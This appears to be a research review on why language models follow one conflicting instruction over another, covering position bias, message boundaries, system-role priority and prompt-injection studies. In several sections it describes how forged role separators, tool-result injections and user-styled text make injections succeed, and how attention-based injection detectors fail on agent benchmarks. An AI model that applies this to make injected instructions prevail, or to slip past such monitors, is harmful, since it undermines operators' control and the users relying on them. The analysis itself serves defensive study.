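The researchers trace the bias to training on single requests, where the loss covers one reply at a time. Their explanation is only a few lines long, so the steps that follow are inferred. In an ordinary training conversation, every user message except the latest already has its reply. The text after the last user separator is therefore nearly always the only thing left to answer, and a model can get a low loss by learning to answer whatever text is there. When a separator divides two tasks, this habit leads the model to answer the second one. When both tasks come after the same separator, the habit favors neither, and the model's other preferences determine which one it answers. This would explain why the four models behaved so similarly when a separator divided the tasks and so differently when none did.

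On this account, the bias comes more from the example conversations than from the loss. The same loss would reward a model for doing two tasks if the replies in its training data did so. The obvious test is to train a model on such data, including some with two user messages in a row, and see whether the bias shrinks, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. It does report that defensive fine-tuning reversed the bias in a fifth model, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the bias as "an inevitable consequence of dialogue formatting".

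Another experiment in the paper gives the account some indirect support. Li and colleagues gave the models one task at a time and varied the separators before and after it. The models were most accurate with the standard format, and Llama 3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 24.5 percentage points higher with the best format than with the worst. The separator just before the reply mattered more than the one at the start. When a user separator replaced the assistant separator, Llama 2 sometimes continued the user's message before answering it. The models had evidently learned behaviors tied to particular separators, as the training explanation requires.

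The same sensitivity suggests a different explanation, though. Two user messages in a row may be so unlike the training data that the model handles the whole prompt badly. Anthropic states in its API documentation that it trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns. The API merges consecutive user messages into a single turn, so a developer who sent the two-message prompt through it in the normal way would lose the boundary that the experiment depends on.

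The gradient scores from the single-task experiment are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. In three of the four models, a user separator just before the reply scored higher than the assistant separator that belonged there (0.893 against 0.541 in Llama 3). In Qwen2, the misplaced separator scored lower (0.180 against 0.217). A model may react to a separator partly because it is out of place, and Li and colleagues' two templates can't distinguish that reaction from a learned habit of answering the latest message.

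### Whether dropping the earlier task is a mistake

The researchers assume that a model should ideally do every task in the prompt. That is reasonable when someone puts two questions in one message, but more debatable when the second question arrives in a new message, because people often move on without waiting for an answer. For example, someone who asks whether a text is spam and then sends a science question may have worked out the first answer themselves, so a model that answers only the science question has arguably responded to the current request.

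The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* offers a standard for such cases, although none of the four models came from OpenAI. Under its rules, a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank only if it contradicts the earlier message, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. A science question does none of these things to a spam check, so a model that followed these rules would normally answer both. (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganised version of the document on 29 October 2026.)

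By that standard the models made a mistake, but they may have misunderstood what the user wanted. A PBI near −1 could come from a model that treats the earlier task as out of date or from one that overlooks it. Explicitly asking for both answers would help separate these cases, because a model that had only misunderstood the user should then do both tasks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) used a prompt of this kind, with a system message that asks for answers to two multiple-choice questions, each on its own labelled line. The labels also show which question each letter answers, which removes the difficulty that led Li and colleagues to exclude such pairs.

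All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so it is also unclear how far the figures apply to current models. Larger models with more varied training might do both tasks or might show the same bias, and we can't predict which from this experiment. The average of −0.909 describes these four models on short, self-contained tasks with no instruction to do both, so it isn't a reliable estimate for chat models in general.

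The security evidence comes from separate tests, in which forged role separators raised the success rate of existing prompt injections by about 18 percentage points on average, and reminders of the trusted instruction lowered it again in most cases. The bias experiment can't show how much of that increase came from position, because its tasks were compatible and came from the same nominal user, so no model had to reject one instruction to follow the other. Conflicting instructions need separate tests. Laddha and colleagues ran some on 14 newer models and found that the models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, and 23% to 63% of the time when they were split across two.

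## Position, message boundaries and role tested separately

An operator's policy usually differs from competing text in position, role and wording at once, so a model that ignores it may be reacting to any of the three. The cause matters because an operator can move or reword a sentence, but only the developer can train the model to prioritise text by role.

In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues published a study that tells these causes apart by sending identical instructions in different positions, roles and messages.

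### Five sources and one choice

Each of the study's 1,080 scenarios has a task and several instructions that can't all be followed in one reply. The instructions conflict over which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format the output, what order to do three steps in, or whether to carry out a restricted action. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. The options were meant to be equally reasonable, so that a model would have no reason to choose one on its merits. A program scores the replies.

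The instructions come from five sources. An operator's policy and a repository's configuration file share the system message. The user's instruction has its own message. A tool result arrives as the reply to a tool call, and a note saved in an earlier session arrives in the user role. Every source except the user has a label line, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The task usually has a separate user message. On gpt-oss, the operator's text goes in the developer message, because the system message holds only the chat format's settings.

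The researchers tested 14 open models: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5 and the two gpt-oss models. They ran each Qwen model with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), while the gpt-oss models always reason. These 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

In one trial, the model must produce a test coverage report for a billing library. The configuration file, in the system message, has an instruction to measure coverage with a tool called cov_branch, while the saved note has an instruction to use cov_line. The model counts as following the configuration file if it calls cov_branch first, and the note if it calls cov_line first. If it calls another tool or asks a question instead, it counts as following neither.

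Laddha and colleagues call a reply "decided" when it is complete and readable and chooses an option requested in one of the sources. Most of their results, and the percentages below unless stated otherwise, are shares of decided replies. If, for example, 45 replies out of 100 follow the configuration file, 15 follow the note and 40 ask a question, the file's share is 75% of decided replies but only 45% of all replies. The gpt-oss models took no action in 18% to 23% of their usable replies, mostly because they asked for missing content, so their results differ considerably between the two counts.

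### One message or two

To test the effect of message boundaries, the researchers set the user's line against the saved note in 270 scenarios. They put both lines and the task in a single user message in one version, and split the same text into three user messages in the other. The task always came last, and the two lines appeared in both orders.

Inside one message, the first line won 72% to 95% of decided replies, depending on the configuration. In separate messages it won 23% to 63%. Splitting the message lowered the first line's share in all 26 configurations, by 20 to 61 percentage points. Some examples:

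| Model | Thinking | First line wins, one message | First line wins, separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 85% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 89% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | On | 80% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | On | 75% | 53% |

Thinking reduced the first line's advantage inside one message at ten of the 12 Qwen sizes, but it never removed it.

The split version separates the lines from the task as well as from each other, so it changes two things. Another result suggests that the first-line advantage doesn't depend on the lines sharing a message with the task. When the operator's policy and the configuration file conflicted inside the system message, with the task elsewhere, the second of the two was followed only 11% to 36% of the time.

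These results can be put on roughly the same scale as the position bias index. Each decided reply follows exactly one line, so if a share p of them follow the first line, its lead is 2p − 1. On that scale, the models scored between +0.45 and +0.89 inside one message and between −0.54 and +0.25 across messages. Li and colleagues (2025) found averages of +0.252 without a separator and −0.909 with one. A message boundary therefore moves newer models in the same direction as the separator did, but less far, and the first line still wins in some of them. The first line clearly lost across messages in eight of ten Qwen 3 configurations and eight of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, while both gpt-oss models were close to even.

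Differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues used tasks that a model could have done together, so a reply could do both or neither. Their second task also came immediately before the reply, whereas here the statement of the task came after both lines.

### Before or after the task

A larger experiment tested every pair of sources against each other and moved the task among them. When the user, the tool result and the saved note gave competing instructions in separate messages, in both orders, Qwen 3 followed the later line 69% to 89% of the time, Qwen 3.5 did so 60% to 81% of the time, and gpt-oss 51% to 58%.

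How often the models followed the later of the two lines depended on where the task was. Qwen3-14B without thinking followed the later line 96% of the time when that line came after the task, and 75% when both lines came before the task. The drop was 17 to 29 points across the Qwen 3 configurations and 3 to 35 points on Qwen 3.5, where it was clear in 13 of the 14 configurations. On gpt-oss the drop was 6 to 11 points, which could be due to chance.

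On Qwen, the later line did worst when both lines came before the task, even though it was then the closer of the two to the task. Closeness to the task therefore can't explain the later line's advantage.

The result fits better with the idea that models favour the latest message. A line that follows the task is in the latest message, but when both lines come before the task, neither is. Order among the earlier messages evidently matters too, because the later line still won 54% to 75% of the time on Qwen 3 when both came before the task.

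Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. That reading makes sense if the line comes from the user, who may have changed their mind, but less sense if it comes from a tool. At most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged, so there is little direct evidence of the models' reasons. In one of the exceptions, Qwen3.5-27B listed five competing instructions and chose the user's as the "most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn".

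The position of the task may also explain some of the difference from the 2025 experiment. Qwen3-14B's 96% for a line after the task corresponds to −0.92 on the index, about the same as Li and colleagues' average with a separator. The task's position doesn't explain the gpt-oss results, where the later line had at most a small advantage wherever the task was.

### A policy in the system message

An operator's policy normally comes first, which is a poor position on Qwen. The system role might be expected to make up for it. In two-way conflicts with a later line, a policy at the start of the system message won 6% to 17% of the time on Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% on gpt-oss-20b and 76% on gpt-oss-120b. (Laddha and colleagues count the repository's configuration file as an operator line here, since it shares the system message, and "policy" covers both below.)

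A fair comparison for the policy is an ordinary instruction that also comes first. Qwen3-14B without thinking followed an earlier line from the user, a tool or a note over a later one 11% of the time, but followed the policy over a later line only 6% of the time. On gpt-oss-120b the figures were 49% and 76%. Something about the policy besides its position helped it on gpt-oss-120b but not on Qwen3-14B.

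The obvious explanation is that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to put developer messages above user messages, but the comparison doesn't isolate training because the two families also differ in their chat formats and the software that ran them. When every usable reply is counted, gpt-oss-120b followed the policy 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%, compared with about 30% for the largest Qwen 3.5 model. Most of gpt-oss-20b's advantage appears only when the many replies in which it didn't act are left out.

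To test the role itself, the researchers sent the same policy, label included, in either the system role or the user role, and either before or after the competing line. The task came after both. The table gives the policy's share of decided replies:

| Model | First, system role | First, user role | Last, system role | Last, user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 10% | 47% | 36% | 47% |
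| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 9% | 25% | 51% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 42% | 47% | Not possible | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

When the policy was sent first, it scored 5 to 38 points lower in the system role than in the user role in all 24 Qwen configurations. An instruction hierarchy is supposed to have the opposite effect. On gpt-oss, the role made little difference on average because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The developer role lowered the policy's score by 11 to 14 points in tool and file-writing tasks, but raised it by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points in ordering and refusal tasks.

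The loss in tool and file-writing tasks appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. It may be caused by the policy's position relative to the tool definitions rather than by its role. All three families' chat formats put these definitions in the system or developer turn, so a policy sent first in that role sits beside them, while the user-role copy comes after them. No configuration showed a clear loss in formatting tasks, which have no task tools to define.

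This makes the tool definitions a plausible cause for Qwen, which also tended to do worse in ordering and refusal tasks, which include tools too. They can't fully explain the results for gpt-oss, which did much better with the developer role in those same tasks. A cleaner test would move the tool definitions and leave the policy where it is.

### Sending the policy last

Moving a system-role policy from first to last raised its share by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3, though it reached a clear majority in only three of the ten configurations. On both gpt-oss models, the share rose by 12 to 20 points, to about 88%. Operators can't use this layout with Qwen 3.5, because its chat template rejects a system message that isn't first.

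Moving the system-role policy to the end also takes it away from the tool definitions. The user-role copies help separate the two effects because they come after the definitions in either position. On Qwen3-14B without thinking, the user-role copy gained 43 points from going last, about as much as the system-role version, so position is enough to explain the improvement. On Qwen3-0.6B without thinking, the user-role copy gained nothing, while the system-role version gained about 25 points. Going last evidently didn't help that model by itself, but the distance from the tool definitions may have.

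On gpt-oss, the user-role copy of the policy did worse when placed last than when placed first. The late policy succeeded only when it also had the developer role, so the benefit on this model depends on both position and role.

These layouts had one competing instruction, and the policy always came after it. In an agent that keeps calling tools, a new tool result could arrive after the policy, so the policy would no longer come last.

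### How much the label matters

Both versions in the role comparison keep the label that calls a line an operator policy or a repository configuration, so the comparison doesn't measure the label's effect. The user-role copies give a rough estimate of it. Averaging a copy's results when it came first and when it came last cancels most of the effect of order, so the copy should win about half the time if its label has no influence. The averages are 40% to 50% on Qwen 3, 44% to 56% on Qwen 3.5, and 61% and 64% on the two gpt-oss models. The labels apparently helped little on Qwen.

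Even the lead on gpt-oss may overstate the label's influence, because a third of the competing lines were tool results, which tend to lose anyway. With both orders pooled, the user's line beat the tool result between 53% and 79% of the time. Part of that gap exists even without a conflict, since models carried out a lone instruction up to 25 points less often when a tool returned it than when the user wrote it. The user's line and the saved note, which share the user role but have different labels, won about equally often in most configurations.

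A label that states a ranking can have more effect. In a separate test, each of two conflicting lines had a priority number, and the system message included the rule that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of decided replies without thinking and 95% with thinking, and gpt-oss-120b followed it in 94%. The smallest model in each Qwen family, without thinking, did no better than chance. The rates are lower as a share of all usable replies, not just decided ones. With thinking on, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B, the best model on this test, drops from 99% to 87%.

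### From two instructions to five

An agent may face more than two conflicting instructions, and results for pairs don't settle what happens then. Laddha and colleagues give an example with three lines, A, B and C. Suppose that in each trial a model ranks the lines in some order and follows the highest-ranked one present. The two models below choose among orders with different probabilities:

| | First model | Second model |
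|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | ABC 50%, BAC 20%, CBA 30% | ABC 20%, BAC 50%, CAB 30% |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| A wins against both others | 50% | 20% |

The two models behave identically on every pair of lines, but when all three lines are present, A usually wins in the first model and is the least likely to win in the second. Predicting the outcome of larger conflicts from pairs therefore requires an assumption about how the pairs combine.

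The researchers tried several such assumptions. The simplest uses only a line's rank in the order of the competing lines. They fitted it to the two-way results and used it to forecast conflicts among three and five sources. They scored each forecast by LS, the average log probability it gave to what actually happened, and compared it with two benchmarks. One is a uniform guess. The other is a reference that knows how often each outcome occurred for that set of sources in that order. The share of the possible improvement that position recovers is

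(LS of position − LS of uniform guess) / (LS of reference − LS of uniform guess)

For Qwen3-14B without thinking, this is (−1.176 + 1.606) / (−0.910 + 1.606), or about 62%. Across configurations, position recovered 50% to 62% on Qwen 3 and 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5, but only 1% on gpt-oss-20b and 27% on gpt-oss-120b. Position alone therefore predicts Qwen 3's behaviour fairly well, but not that of gpt-oss.

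The forecasts improved in all 26 configurations when they included whether each line came before or after the task. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved them in ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations and on both gpt-oss models, but in only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. Even the reference's most likely winner won in only 44% to 70% of replies, because the outcome also varied with the scenario, the position of the task and chance.

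### Conflicts between turns

Earlier evidence about order comes from conversations with more than one turn. Zhang and colleagues put a formatting rule in the system message, followed by a complete exchange between user and assistant, and then by the user's current request. They varied which parts of the conversation contradicted the rule. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the replies kept to the rule, averaged over six models from 2024 that include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B:

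| Where the rule is | What contradicts it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In one user message with the request | Nothing | 85.9 |
| System message | Nothing | 79.6 |
| System message | The earlier exchange | 68.9 or 59.5, depending on how much of it conflicts |
| System message | The earlier exchange and the current request | 17.7 |
| Current request | The earlier exchange | 84.2 |

A contradiction in the latest message lowered scores far more than one in an earlier turn. GPT-4o, the best of the six models at resolving conflicts overall, scored only 28.6 when both turns contradicted the system message. When the rule was in the latest message instead of the system message, an earlier contradiction had little effect.

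Zhang and colleagues expected that last result, since developers typically train models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes their mind. It is also the right behaviour, because both instructions come from the user. The worrying score is 17.7, where the models let a user override the operator.

Position alone may not explain the drop from 59.5 to 17.7, because the contradicting rule appears twice in the second case and once in the first, and its second appearance is in the same message as the question it applies to. The operator's rule always has the system role and comes first, so the experiment can't separate the effects of role and position. It does show that the models didn't simply rank system text above user text, and that the turn in which the contradiction appeared made a large difference. The models are old, and the scores may not apply to their successors.

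### Separating a system message from a user message

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared conflicts between the system and user messages with the same conflicts inside a single user message. The study tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in English or in Spanish. Every model followed the constraints at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the constraints themselves weren't too difficult to follow.

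Their System Authority Delta is how often a model follows the system's constraint in the two-message version, minus how often it follows the corresponding constraint when both constraints are in one user message. A positive score is meant to show that the system role helps. Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45 and gpt-oss-20b +0.20. Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.15, Llama-3.3-70B −0.26 and Llama-3.1-8B −0.29. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last three "anti-hierarchy" models.

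The comparison behind that name moves the constraint into a new role and across a message boundary at the same time, so it can't show that the system role itself works against an instruction, even though the name suggests it does. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two lines loses 20 to 61 points from a boundary alone, when both lines stay in the user role. A drop that large could produce all three negative scores even if the system role had no effect or helped slightly. The positive scores may likewise understate how much the role helps, since it had to outweigh the effect of the boundary. This is only an inference, because the boundary test didn't include Llama, Gemma or Qwen2.5.

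Gemma-3-27B, one of the eight models, provides an accidental check because its chat template has no separate system role and joins the system text to the user's message. Both versions of the conflict therefore reach the model in nearly the same form, and its score was +0.02. A third version, with the two constraints in successive user messages, would show how much of the other models' scores comes from the message boundary.

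### Short instructions and open models

Laddha and colleagues tested models from three families and two companies. The results differ so much between Qwen and gpt-oss that they are a weak basis for predicting what a third company's models would do. The researchers tested no closed models, whose providers can add system text or rearrange messages without the user seeing.

Most of the instructions were single, artificial lines in English, and each source's label had only one wording. None of the instructions was an attack. A line in a tool result about which file format to use is a much milder competing instruction than text written to take over an agent.

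The researchers also tested longer text in 50 of the tool and file-writing scenarios, placing each instruction in the middle of something more realistic, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words or a page of saved notes. The models still followed the later line more than half the time in nearly every configuration. But some of the models that had followed the policy most often now followed it much less. When the policy was sent first, its share fell from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b, from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b, and from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B without thinking. Several models that had mostly ignored the bare policy followed it more often when it was in longer text. A real system prompt is usually longer than one line, so the results for bare instructions probably overstate how often the gpt-oss models would follow a policy in practice.

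## Why position can change which instruction is followed

In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the first of two conflicting instructions usually won when both were in one message, but it lost much of that advantage when each had its own message. A good explanation has to account for both results. Researchers have looked for causes in how attention is computed and in the conversations models learn from, and they have searched inside models for signals that accompany following an injected instruction. Many of the internal findings are correlations, which don't show that the signal produces the model's choice. A few experiments test this by changing the signal and checking whether the reply changes too.

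### Causal masking and distance decay

A rule called the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this rule favours early tokens in a simplified network, and that the effect grows with the number of layers.

Take a prompt of four tokens, each of which divides its attention equally among the tokens it can use. After one layer, the fourth token holds an equal mixture of all four, with a weight of 0.25 on each. The second layer averages again, but this time it averages mixtures. The first token still holds only itself, the second is half token 1, the third is one-third token 1 and the fourth is one-quarter token 1. Token 1's share of the result is therefore

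¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

Token 4 can contribute only through its own position, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06. Early tokens get larger shares because their information has more routes to the end of the prompt.

Many models also have a positional encoding that weakens attention between distant tokens. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for each step of distance. If m is 1 and the scores are otherwise equal, each step back divides a token's weight by about 2.7. The fourth token's weights then work out as follows:

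| Attention | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal mask only | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Mask and decay | 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Mask and decay | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Mask and decay | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

With decay, the last token dominates after the first layer. But the second layer triples the first token's share, and by the fourth layer the first token has the largest share by a narrow margin. Wu and colleagues show that, more generally, stronger decay favours recent tokens and more layers favour early ones. By their approximation, the most influential token is t/(e^m − 1) steps back, where t is the number of layers after the first. The approximation is rough, since for four layers and m = 1 it gives 1.7 steps, while the most influential token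 in the example is three steps back.

Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues found that it also produces a decay with distance, though a much weaker one, provided the model relies on the slowest-turning components.

Their main theorem concerns the causal mask without decay. As the number of layers t grows, the first token's share approaches 1, and the share of the token in place j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that each layer contains only one attention unit and that the network's weight matrices are limited in size, which keeps every permitted attention weight above some minimum.

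Real networks have many attention units in each layer, further processing between them, and residual connections, which carry a token's old representation forward and add the result of attention to it. The residual connections strongly affect how much weight each position gets. Suppose that, in the example without decay, each layer keeps half of a token's old representation and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the weights are 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, so the first and last positions each get more weight than either of the two between them.

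*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) analyses the general case and finds that, with residual connections, influence need not collapse onto the first token and is often U-shaped across positions. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of how much each input token mattered had about 85% less error than predictions from attention alone. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also accounts for residual connections, without which the theorem would predict an advantage only for the beginning.

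We can't tell from any of this which of two instructions a real model will follow. An instruction can influence a reply without being followed, since a reply that declines a request also depends on the words of the request. In a Llama 3 prompt, the token the theorem favours is the marker for the start of the text, which isn't part of any instruction. Attention scores also depend on content, so training can produce attention units that pick out a relevant sentence almost anywhere in the prompt.

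The behavioural results don't give much support to the prediction about depth either. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36, but the first line's share inside one message was about five points lower in the deeper model, with or without thinking. This is weak evidence, because the difference in depth is small and the models differ in other ways.

The effect of the message boundary is harder to explain by architecture alone. Putting the two lines in separate messages adds a few separator tokens but keeps the lines in the same order and at nearly the same distance from the reply. Neither masking nor decay explains why the first line then loses so much of its advantage.

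### What conversations teach

Training is a more natural explanation for the boundary effect. Li and colleagues' account of single-request training implies that a model can learn to answer whatever follows the last user separator.

Distance from the reply would be a much less reliable cue. If a user pastes a long article below a request, the request ends up thousands of tokens from the reply. If a user sends a three-word follow-up to a brief answer, the previous question is still close to the reply, even though the model has already answered it. A model that relied on distance would often choose the wrong instruction in both cases, whereas the last user separator would usually be a good guide. Training that rewards good replies should therefore make models sensitive to separators, and a few extra tokens at a boundary should be able to change which instruction the model follows.

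The two explanations are compatible, because a learned habit has to operate through attention. The architecture allows many attention patterns, and training determines which ones the model uses.

The training explanation, however, doesn't account for why the first line takes priority within a message. People may tend to put their main request first and the details later, or the causal mask may contribute, but the behavioural tests can't distinguish these possibilities. It also doesn't explain why order across messages made almost no difference for the gpt-oss models. Their training conversations may have been different, but that explanation could be given for any model that didn't fit the pattern.

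Experiments that vary the training data are more informative. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight item-label pairs followed by a query item. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. To test for a positional preference, they put the same item in two places, counted the label at one of them as correct, and then swapped which place was correct.

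When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, the networks favoured earlier positions, and those with more layers did so more strongly. When the match was always at the start or the end, two-layer networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. Two-layer networks with only a causal mask learned only the preference for the start. The training data therefore determined which preferences the networks learned, within limits set by the architecture. The experiment changed the training data directly, but its task, looking up a label, is very different from choosing between instructions.

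Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that ordinary text can also teach a language model to give less weight to distant material. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how quickly the difference in its internal states shrank. Before training, the difference in the eleventh layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, shrank by about 22% with each doubling of distance, compared with about 37% after training. The change began within the first 512 of 143,000 training steps.

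Pythia has had no chat training, so its bias towards recent text can't come from conversations. Some of the bias probably comes from learning to predict text in general, and chat training then adds the habits tied to separators.

### Attention during an injection

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied how attention shifts inside a chat model when two instructions compete, using the attention weights from the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Certain heads put much of their weight on the trusted instruction when the data was harmless, but that weight shifted to the injected instruction when the data contained one. The paper calls this shift the distraction effect.

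They used this to build a detector. To choose the heads, they compared 30 generated sentences with and without a simple injection. They kept a head only if its average weight on the trusted instruction, minus four standard deviations, was still higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. The focus score is the mean over the chosen heads:

FS = (1/|H|) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢʰ

H is the set of chosen heads, i runs over the tokens of the trusted instruction, and αᵢʰ is the weight that head h puts on token i. If three heads put 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of their weight on the instruction, the score is 0.5. If an injection lowers these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score falls to 0.2. The detector flags a prompt when the score is below a threshold.

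Types of attack with higher success rates also drew more attention away from the trusted instruction. Hung and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the reply changed, so this pattern doesn't establish that the attacks work by capturing attention. Some of the shift may also occur because attention weights sum to one, so adding any text to the data tends to leave less attention for the instruction. The trusted instruction always came before the data, so the experiment can't show how much the position of either instruction mattered.

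Two studies from October 2026 tested how reliable the signal is. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) used the same five models on newer benchmarks. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

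Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on a collection of short injections, but only 0.57 on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks with injections in tool results. On the AgentDojo prompts, the focus scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of heads put a larger share of their attention on the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of what the method assumes.

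A classifier that used every head, and could count a rise in attention as a sign of attack, scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, while Attention Tracker scored 0.62 with the same examples. Attention therefore still helped identify the injections, but the change was not a simple shift away from the trusted instruction. The exact proportions are uncertain because the sample had only 51 cases and the direction of change was unstable for about a quarter of the heads.

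Kawasaki and Lee tested whether a prompt contained an injection, not whether the model followed it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) distinguished between the two. They compared five internal signals in Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. The injections succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

Attention Tracker distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, the highest of the five signals on both models. For failed attacks, its AUROC was only 0.691 and 0.636. A classifier trained to detect whether a prompt contains an injection showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.637 and 0.821 on successful attacks and 0.898 and 0.980 on failed ones. Evidently, a model can represent an injection strongly without following it.

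These results may help explain the poor scores on AgentDojo. If many of the injections there failed, a signal that mainly tracks success would have missed them. Kawasaki and Lee didn't separate successes from failures, so this is only a possibility.

The link between attention and success is still a correlation. A model about to carry out an instruction has to use the instruction's words, so attention would shift towards them whatever made the model choose that instruction. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, and the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. Gupta and Tembey call for matched attacks and causal interventions.

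Xiang's findings give another reason to interpret attention weights cautiously. Heads in trained networks put much of their weight on the first token and on delimiters, which gave the network no information about the prompt's content. Information about a prompt can also reach the reply through later tokens that already carry it, and the weight on the prompt itself doesn't measure this. Li and colleagues' gradient scores are correlational too.

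### Changing the model's state at one layer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, instead changed models' internal states directly. They gave five open models the role of a customer-service assistant for one company, then sent queries designed to pull them out of that role. Each layer of a model produces a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers that the next layer works from. The researchers averaged the last prompt token's hidden states over runs in which the model had resisted these attacks. In runs where the model would otherwise comply with an attack, they replaced that token's hidden state at one layer with the average and checked whether the model now resisted.

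In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, replacing the state at layer 16 turned compliance into resistance in 15.5% of cases, and replacing it at layer 24 did so in 90.5%. The most effective layer in each of the five models was between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

A large disturbance might stop an attack just by breaking the model, so the researchers ran controls on prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to resistance. Inserting the average state from resisting runs at layer 24 raised the resistance rate from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average state from complying runs left the rate at 54%, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depended on the content of the inserted state, not just the size of the change.

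A simple classifier could recognise an attack from the hidden states with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first, but the experiment doesn't show where the network computes the choice between instructions. At layer 24, replacing only the output of attention changed the outcome in 21.4% of cases, as did replacing only the output of the layer's other component. Most of the relevant information had therefore arrived from earlier layers. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, not as the place where the network computes the choice.

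Another possible reason for the weak effect in early layers is that the intervention changed only the last token. The words of the attack were still in the prompt, so later layers could attend to them again and undo the change.

The effect was also much smaller outside the main test. On two public collections of more varied attacks, intervening at the best layer changed the outcome in only about 12% of cases. On 600 indirect injections, inserting the average state from resisting runs worked in 43.3% of cases, the same rate as a random change. In a separate pilot with 44 indirect injections, an average taken from direct attacks worked in 95.5% of cases, so the weaker result may be partly due to the quality of the inserted state. Changing a single token's state also had less effect in agents, in models that reason before answering and in models that route tokens through different subnetworks.

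The study shows that certain late hidden states can control compliance, at least in simple settings. The researchers didn't swap the order of the instructions, so the study doesn't show whether position helps produce those states. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning also suggested that models develop the ability to recognise attacks in the first round of training, and that instruction tuning reduces compliance and sharpens the difference between the late hidden states.

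### Position as a sign of role

Position might also work indirectly, by changing which role the model internally assigns to a piece of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the assigned role with role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a token's hidden state to estimate the probability that it is system text, user text, a tool result, the model's reasoning or the model's reply. They trained the probes on identical web passages placed inside each role's markers, so the probes could learn only what the markers changed.

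Even when typical user text was inside tool markers, the probes gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on which of the four models was tested. The text's style affected the models' internal state more than the marker did.

This score also predicted whether injections worked. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the injected request stayed the same while the text around it varied. The injection succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probability of being user text and 70% in the group with the highest. Gupta and Tembey's adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to system text instead, separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from them.

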